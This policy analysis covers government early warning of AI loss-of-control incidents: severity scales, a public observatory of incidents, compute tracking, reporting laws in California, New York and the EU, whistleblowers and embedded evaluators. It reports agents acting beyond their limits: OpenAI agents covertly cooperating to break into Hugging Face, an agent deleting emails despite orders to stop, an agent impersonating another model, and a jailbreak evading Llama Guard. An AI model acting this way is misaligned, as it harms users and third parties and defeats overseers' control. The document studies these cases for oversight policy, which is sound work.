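The scale most closely resembles the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the proposal also cites. Both use the same six level names and colours, from white for baseline to black for emergency. In the cyber schema, an incident at Level 3 or above counts as "significant", and a 2016 presidential directive requires federal agencies to form a joint coordination group in response. The AI scale does not tie any of its levels to a similar response.

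An official could fix most of this without any new science. They would have to specify whether one condition is enough, give the decision to a body such as CAISI or UK AISI, and tie at least one modest action to Level 3, such as a call within a few hours between the developer, the evaluators and the cyber defence agency. They would also need a rule for lowering the level, or it would only ever go up. Speed is a harder problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond. The agent inside Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, so a committee that reviewed the threat level weekly could have missed the entire event.

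### Collecting complaints from the public

A warning scale depends on warning signs, and most of these are in company logs that governments cannot read. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a source that needs neither company cooperation nor legal powers. Its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by UK AISI, collects X posts in which users report alarming behaviour by AI systems. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype worked.

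The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed 94.6 percent and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to pick the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

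"Scheming" is a strong word for many of these incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count behaviour as "scheming-related" if it is either covert or misaligned. In one case, an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent failed to start a different AI model as requested and pretended to be that model for seven hours. The highest-scoring case, at 8, involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

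The worst damage mostly came from mistakes. One agent wiped a company's online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Another, told to clear a cache, erased a user's whole drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions may explain such cases better than any hidden goal. A warning system needs to distinguish between the two causes, because better models should make fewer mistakes but may become better at concealment.

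### What the rising count means

The main finding is that recorded incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and generally negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so an increase in complaints about AI cannot by itself explain the rise in incidents.

The increase might still have little to do with the models' inclination to scheme. Several popular coding agents came out during those five months, along with OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents. If five times as many people gave agents access to their files, five times as many would have incidents to report, even if the models behaved no differently. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how many interactions took place without incident, and only the AI companies have that figure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues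 say their method cannot measure how inclined a model is to scheme.

The count also depends heavily on the cutoff score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A slightly stricter scorer would have removed most of the dataset. To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Claude's agreement with their combined verdict was 0.77. That is encouraging, but a combined verdict is easier to match than one person's, and the researchers chose Claude because it did best of nine models on those same 52 posts. They also used Claude to judge incidents in which Claude itself had often misbehaved.

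The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave the exact numbers as 306 in July, 158 in June and 1,664 so far in 2026. July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as the 10.0 a day in the 32 days to 12 March. The figures therefore don't show steady acceleration. Either the count fell by half in between and then recovered, or the Observatory changed its method.

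A source like this misses many cases, and it misses more from some groups than others. Eastern Eye reported that software developers had posted most of the 2026 cases and that the Observatory considered its total an undercount. Companies seldom let staff post screenshots of internal failures, and people who use chatbots for health or benefits advice are less likely than developers to realise that a strange answer is worth reporting. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and pranksters and hostile states would have a reason to inflate the count if a government started taking it seriously.

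More seriously, the Observatory records only deceptions that somebody noticed. If an agent hides its deception well, the incident never enters the data, so the count could fall because models have become safer or because they have become better at hiding it. The method also excludes experiments, but the most serious incidents of the summer happened during evaluations. Hugging Face's own defences caught one, and Anthropic found others by reviewing 141,006 of its test runs. A search of X would have found these incidents only after the companies announced them.

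For early warning about ordinary products, the Observatory is still better than the alternatives. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which has long relied on news stories, added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026. The Observatory logged 464 in June and July alone, though its bar for an incident is much lower. It is also fast. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, while an emergency team may need to know within minutes. They compare their approach to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators do not believe every card, but they use sudden clusters to decide which drugs to look at. The comparison is fair, except that the medicines regulator has to read the cards and can withdraw a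 drug, whereas nobody in government has a duty to respond to a spike in the Observatory's count.

### Spying on AI development

Watching how models behave gives late warning, because a model has to exist before it can misbehave. A government would get earlier warning by knowing who is about to build a much more capable one. Intelligence agencies are used to this kind of work abroad. They could track chip purchases, the construction and power supply of data centres, the movements of leading researchers, and whether a laboratory has stopped publishing. They could also test foreign models and intercept communications about what unreleased models can do.

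At home, the most useful information is more specific. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the warning sign was a model that made AI research ten times faster, and only the company's own staff could see that speedup.

American intelligence agencies have little legal freedom to seek early warning from AI companies in the United States. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police or internal security role. Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence collection since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person", with much the same protection as a citizen. Agencies may use public information or whatever the company agrees to hand over, and the FBI can investigate foreign spies who target the company. But agencies may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about the domestic activities of US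 persons. The CIA therefore has more legal freedom to collect intelligence on a laboratory in Hangzhou than on one in San Francisco, where several of the world's most capable models are made.

There are good reasons for these limits, since an agency that could secretly read a company's files because its product might be dangerous could use the same argument to spy on a newspaper or a political party. But the limits mean that early warning about American models has to come through openly declared channels, such as testing agreements, reporting duties and whistleblowers, rather than espionage.

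Official directives take the same approach. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority, aimed at theft. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, but set no deadline or budget for this. Congress, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must study the likely path towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and adversaries' progress towards it. It may well produce useful forecasts, but it focuses on what the armed forces should adopt, govern and defend against. None of the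 three directives makes an intelligence agency responsible for noticing that an American company is losing control of its model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closer. It lists loss of control among the incidents that the Energy Department may need to evaluate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise its definition as covering any system that behaves contrary to human instruction, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts shutdown. Nearly everything in the Observatory's files would qualify on that wording, so a department with a few dozen evaluators would need a way to pick out the cases that matter.

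*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it publicly. Secrecy is normal for indicators aimed at an enemy, who would otherwise avoid triggering them. It works less well here because engineers cannot report that a model has crossed a threshold they have never seen. The government would at least have to show the thresholds to the people who run the tests.

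### Counting chips

Somani and colleagues recommended that governments track computing power, or compute, the one input to advanced AI that outsiders can measure. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers and fill buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

The United States has tried this once. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report plans to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of the theoretical speed, so they would take about five weeks. A government that knew about every such cluster would therefore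 have had a few weeks' notice of a very large model, and more if the company reported its plans on time. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump rescinded the order.

Bringing it back would restore a useful signal about who is building what, though a weaker one than in 2023, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation and now improve models a good deal after the main training run. Smuggled chips would not appear in any register. The amount of compute also doesn't predict how a model will behave, since two models trained with the same number of operations could differ completely in whether they obey a shutdown command.

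The Hugging Face intrusion shows the limits of monitoring from outside, since satellite images of the data centre would have shown no change. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. According to OpenAI, its agents were already working together on the plan in early May, more than two months before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

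## What should AI companies have to report, and how fast?

Governments cannot read developers' logs, so they depend on companies to report what is in them. A reporting law has to define an incident clearly enough for an engineer to recognise one and set a deadline short enough for the report to be useful.

### The national security case

The most detailed scheme is in Ortega (2025), *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He wrote it at Apollo Research and based it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where one accident could kill thousands of people. Companies in those industries must report some events that hurt nobody. In 2024, for example, a Connecticut nuclear operator notified its regulator that a plant's secondary containment had been inoperable for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown.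 Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, and nuclear operators must report events within one to 24 hours, depending on severity.

Ortega's regime begins before a model's release, when the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. The case makes a broad claim, for instance that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Narrower claims support it, such as that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security specialist find and exploit software flaws. Test results support the narrower claims. For example, a test could show that novices using the model find no more flaws than novices without it.

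An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert intercept communications at critical infrastructure, and then finds that the model has helped a non-expert customer do this at an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer has to report the incident.

Ortega prefers this to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's definition covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Few engineers on a night shift could judge whether a flood of junk traffic aimed at a water treatment plant might plausibly become a national emergency. They could more easily compare the event with a document their colleagues wrote in advance.

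A developer that discovers an incident must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. It could call a phone line staffed day and night or send a standard form to a monitored address. The first report is short and covers what led up to the incident, its effects so far and what the company has done about it. If the harm is still spreading, the agency coordinates containment with other departments and private companies.

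After the emergency, the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the company's documents and the model. It can then order all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to change their safeguards. Regulators in other industries have done this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the aviation regulator required reinforced cockpit doors.

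### Ortega's example

In Ortega's hypothetical case, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to electricity grid employees, presumably to bring the grid down. The company had acknowledged in its national security case that the model could help with a cyberattack, but claimed that its guardrails would withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. The emails weaken that claim, so this counts as an incident.

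Six hours after the discovery, the company phones the agency. It describes the attack, says it has blocked the attacker's access, and passes on what it knows about the attacker's identity. The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack has not yet happened, and gives the attacker's internet addresses to the police.

Twenty days later, the agency looks for the cause. It obtains the complete record of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak that got past Llama Guard, a small model that screens requests and answers. Its staff try many variations of the prompts and work out which parts made the jailbreak work. The agency then requires developers that had overlooked deceptive emails to add them to their national security cases, and requires developers to test models against a new set of jailbreaks before release.

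The example shows how the steps fit together, but it is a case of misuse, in which the company can cut off the human attacker's access. If a model were acting against its developer, the developer might not be able to cut it off, and might not have noticed anything to report. Ortega leaves open how hard developers should have to look for incidents.

Ortega also acknowledges that companies would have an incentive to write short, vague cases, because a company that makes fewer claims has fewer claims to weaken. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "no unacceptable cyber risk". But then the engineer on duty must decide whether an event weakens such a general claim, which is close to the judgement that the scheme was supposed to spare her. Ortega sets no standard of evidence for this decision.

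On the five questions, the proposal has a clear deadline and a better trigger than most. It describes the legal powers in some detail but doesn't name the agency or give a budget. Its bigger weakness is that it covers only models that a company has released to the public. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing, so the proposal as written would not have covered them. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write national security cases for models used internally as well.

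### Broader schemes

In *AI incident reporting*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane (2024) proposed that the British government collect reports of many kinds of AI failure, including wrongly stopped benefits and chatbots that give dangerous advice, as well as misaligned agents. He noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and that the responsible department had no central picture of them.

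As first steps, he proposed that the government report incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. These steps need no new law and don't require frontier developers to report anything. Later proposals for Britain would require developers to report.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has argued for combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. It has also argued for standard fields covering the type of incident, the severity of harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Standard fields let an analyst compare incidents at different companies and spot a pattern. They do little for an official who needs to know within the hour whether to wake a minister, and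 Ortega's phone call is more useful for that purpose.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California enacted the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Its voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but Meta declined to sign it.

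This comparison draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2025, voluntary |
| What counts as an incident | Tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage); loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The same | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property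 or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| Is loss of control named? | Yes, if it causes death or injury | Yes, if it causes death or injury | Not as a reporting category, but a model copying out its own weights is |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
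| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
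| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered | Unclear if the model never goes on the market |

Neither state law defines "loss of control", so the disagreements over its meaning would matter in court. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of an incident.

The deadlines in California and New York differ because of a late political bargain. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won a 72-hour deadline and a "reasonable belief" test. The test may matter more than the shorter deadline, since a company can investigate for a long time before it is certain that an incident took place.

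New York will also require large developers to share the cost of running the new office, and each must file the names of three people officials can contact.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Both states reserve them for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these provisions if they fail to do so. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut that state's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

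### The incidents that SB 53 missed

These amendments mattered within a year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was killed or injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so the only clause that might have applied was the one about models that deceive their developer. The agents had cooperated covertly, but it was arguable whether they had deceived OpenAI, whether a test of hacking ability was "designed to elicit" such behaviour, and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the clause applied. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold.

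Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, told Pho that Newsom made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face case would have been more likely to qualify under that definition, though companies could have disputed whether the increase in risk was demonstrable.

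OpenAI revealed its part in the break-in voluntarily. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This definition would exclude a model that copied itself to a server it had rented, because there would be no third-party victim. Yet such a model would be much harder to recover than one that had stolen a few files.

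The monitoring requirement might do more good than any deadline. Every deadline in the table starts when the company finds out about an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so even a one-hour deadline would have produced a report only after the attack was over. The EU code partly addresses this because signatories agree to track relevant information before an incident and to report patterns of near misses. But the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

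Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

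### Models used only inside the company

A loss of control could begin during internal use, because companies use their newest models for their own research months before release. The two state laws go further than Ortega's proposal here. Companies must report whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, though a company may propose another reasonable schedule, which in New York the office must accept.

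The summaries are limited as a warning system because each company assesses its own models and reports only once a quarter. A summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned that OpenAI's agents were working together in May, but only if someone at the company had noticed.

Nobody outside California's government can tell how many incident reports companies have filed there, because the state exempts both the reports and the summaries from its public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, starting in January 2027. New York's first annual report is due in 2028.

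### Whistleblowers

If a company overlooks or hides an incident, the government depends on the company's employees to report it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

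The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming is not covered, and the legislature removed contractors late in the process. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints that these changes left the protection weak. California's general whistleblower law still covers everyone else, but it protects people who report breaches of the law, so someone who reported a dangerous event that broke no law would have little protection.

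On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

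Nobody can judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. But SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is entirely right. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees. However, the law protects only disclosures made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, and METR is none of these. Outside evaluators are often best able to understand a technical warning, so adding approved evaluators to the list would be a sensible amendment. The legislature would have to define which evaluators qualify, or an employee could claim protection for almost any leak.

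New York's act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that existing legal protections for AI whistleblowers were limited. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for them that allowed anonymous communication, and the Commission opened a channel in November 2025.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

A broad duty to report could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026. If one in a hundred weakened a claim in a national security case, Ortega's agency would receive hundreds of reports, each due within 24 hours. He replies that most events involving AI weaken no claim, and that his regime covers only extreme threats. Nuclear regulators have a better answer: they vary the deadline with severity, requiring a phone call only when something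 may still be spreading and accepting other reports in batches. Singer and colleagues say one of the choices California must make early is how to sort incident information. Over-reporting is so far hypothetical, but California's threshold has already excluded the most serious incident of the summer.

Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or show hackers where the weaknesses are. The state laws largely address this concern. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing any report to another agency. But this means that others learn little, including developers who may be running the same kind of test with the same flaw. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) say the law's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility. Ortega proposes letting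 the agency order every relevant developer to fix the flaw without publishing the report. The planned AI-ISAC could pass on warnings voluntarily.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer, because a company's report could be used as evidence against it. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack although no law required it to. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing. But silence would not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face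 had already caught the intruder and was looking for its source.

Lawmakers have offered companies some reassurance. Signatories to the EU code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as an attempt to soften the effect of liability. Neither provision stops a prosecutor or a victim from using what a report reveals.

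Aviation rules go further. US courts may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could copy both rules without protecting reckless companies, because victims could still sue on other evidence and a company that concealed an incident would get no waiver. Lawmakers would then have good reason to raise the fine for concealment well above $1 million, because a fine of only $1 million gives a company little financial reason to file a report that might lead to lawsuits.

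## Should government officials work inside AI companies?

Even a well-drafted reporting law gives a government only what a company has noticed and chosen to pass on. The argument for stationing government liaisons at frontier developers is that they might hear about a problem in a meeting, before the company's lawyers do. Proposals for liaisons usually also include security clearances for a few company staff, so that they can hear government secrets, and classified briefings between companies and officials.

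### Liaisons

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil and colleagues, contains the clearest version of the liaison proposal. It proposes that the government place auditors in companies whose systems have major national security implications, much like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, attend company meetings and regularly interview staff. They would probably ask about the same topics as the paper's separate monthly interviews, which cover the model's most impressive abilities, how much it speeds up research, which abilities seem dangerous to national security, and how seriously the company takes safety.

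In the team's loss-of-control scenario, an auditor at the weekly research meeting would hear about the tenfold speedup and could phone Washington that afternoon.

But Wasil and colleagues don't specify which agency would employ the auditors, what information they could pass on, or what would happen if a company refused to let them in. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right of access, but an AI company could refuse, so the first version of this arrangement would probably be a written agreement. It could let the auditors see test results, incident logs and safety plans, but not source code or weights, which would add little to a warning and do the most damage if they leaked. The auditors would report signs of imminent danger straight to a duty officer at CAISI or CISA. Everything else could go into a regular report, which the company would first check for trade secrets.

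Placing two officials at each of five AI companies, the same number as at a nuclear plant, would take only ten people. They could not do much testing, though, and would mostly listen. The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks this autumn on one question about one company, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work.

A government liaison at OpenAI could have sped up the response to the Hugging Face break-in by telling CISA and Hugging Face as soon as OpenAI's engineers worked out what had happened. Listening to staff would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own staff traced it to their tests only after it was over.

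### Clearances and classified briefings

Engineers at AI companies can usually report information to the government without a security clearance, because it is not normally classified when it leaves the company. Clearances are needed when the government shares classified information with the company.

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, for example, describes a theft scenario in which intelligence agencies have picked up signs that a foreign state knows about a powerful new model and may be planning to steal it. The people who could lock down the weights work for the company, and if none of them has a clearance, the agencies may be unable to explain why they should hurry.

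In the United States, a federal agency or a contractor that already does classified work must sponsor a person for a security clearance and show why they need it. Investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past, which can take months. Even people with a clearance can discuss classified information only in an approved room, usually on government premises or at a cleared contractor. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some people who run private infrastructure, so it could do the same for the security chiefs of AI companies.

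Wasil and colleagues propose security clearances only for an extreme case, in which the government moves the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. Anthropic made a more ordinary request in March 2025, asking the White House for faster clearances for industry staff and for classified and unclassified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. President Biden had already told agencies, in his October 2024 national security memorandum, to give developers timely information about cyberattacks and spying.

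A 2025 project shows how such a channel can work without giving everyone at a company a security clearance. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, had tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. They then wrote a list of warning signs that they were allowed to share with the company, while the secrets stayed with the government. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones.

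Briefings in the other direction mainly aim to teach officials to recognise a warning. Wasil and colleagues want more briefings and training for the White House and the security departments. Egan and colleagues want their proposed working group on AI and national security to report regularly to Congress, and they argue that companies lack the expertise and commercial incentive to manage national security risks alone. Congress has held at least one such session, on 15 September 2026, when the House science committee met Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face to discuss loss-of-control incidents (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The meeting came eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

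### What exists now

Government testers already work closely with the companies, though mostly from outside. CAISI tests models before release, and in 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI has attacked unreleased versions of Anthropic's safeguards so that the company could strengthen them. These arrangements between technical teams are useful, but they give officials no regular view of what happens inside the companies between tests.

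The outsiders who work inside AI companies are private evaluators, not government officials. They argue that outside tests come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators used to see a model shortly before release, when the company might have been using it internally for months. It adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that models may notice they are being tested.

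Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun with a team from METR, which EconoTimes puts at six people. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

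| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests |
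| What the company can remove from reports | Anything in agreed categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the removed material | How redactions affected the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm what employees told them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

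The rule on internal-only models matters most for early warning, because a dangerous model is likely to be internal-only when the danger first appears. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that an unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, but no government office is on the distribution list. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-level".

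METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes disclosure periods, which let the company ask an assessor to delay publication.

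Conversations with staff are the most restricted part of the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. But about five weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed a researcher who said the dispute was about how he had talked to METR. An employee with bad news might well decide not to approach an assessor.

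### What METR learned

METR began work inside Anthropic in August and published the first results on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews, took no payment, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

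In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is close to the kind of warning sign that Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to hear about. A government would want to know about that disagreement promptly, but the public learned of it more than three months after the July models.

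METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Two exercises are too few to show a trend, but it makes sense that evaluators who see more evidence can publish a smaller share of it. An official with a legal right to the full evidence would be much better placed to judge it.

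### Would officials be captured?

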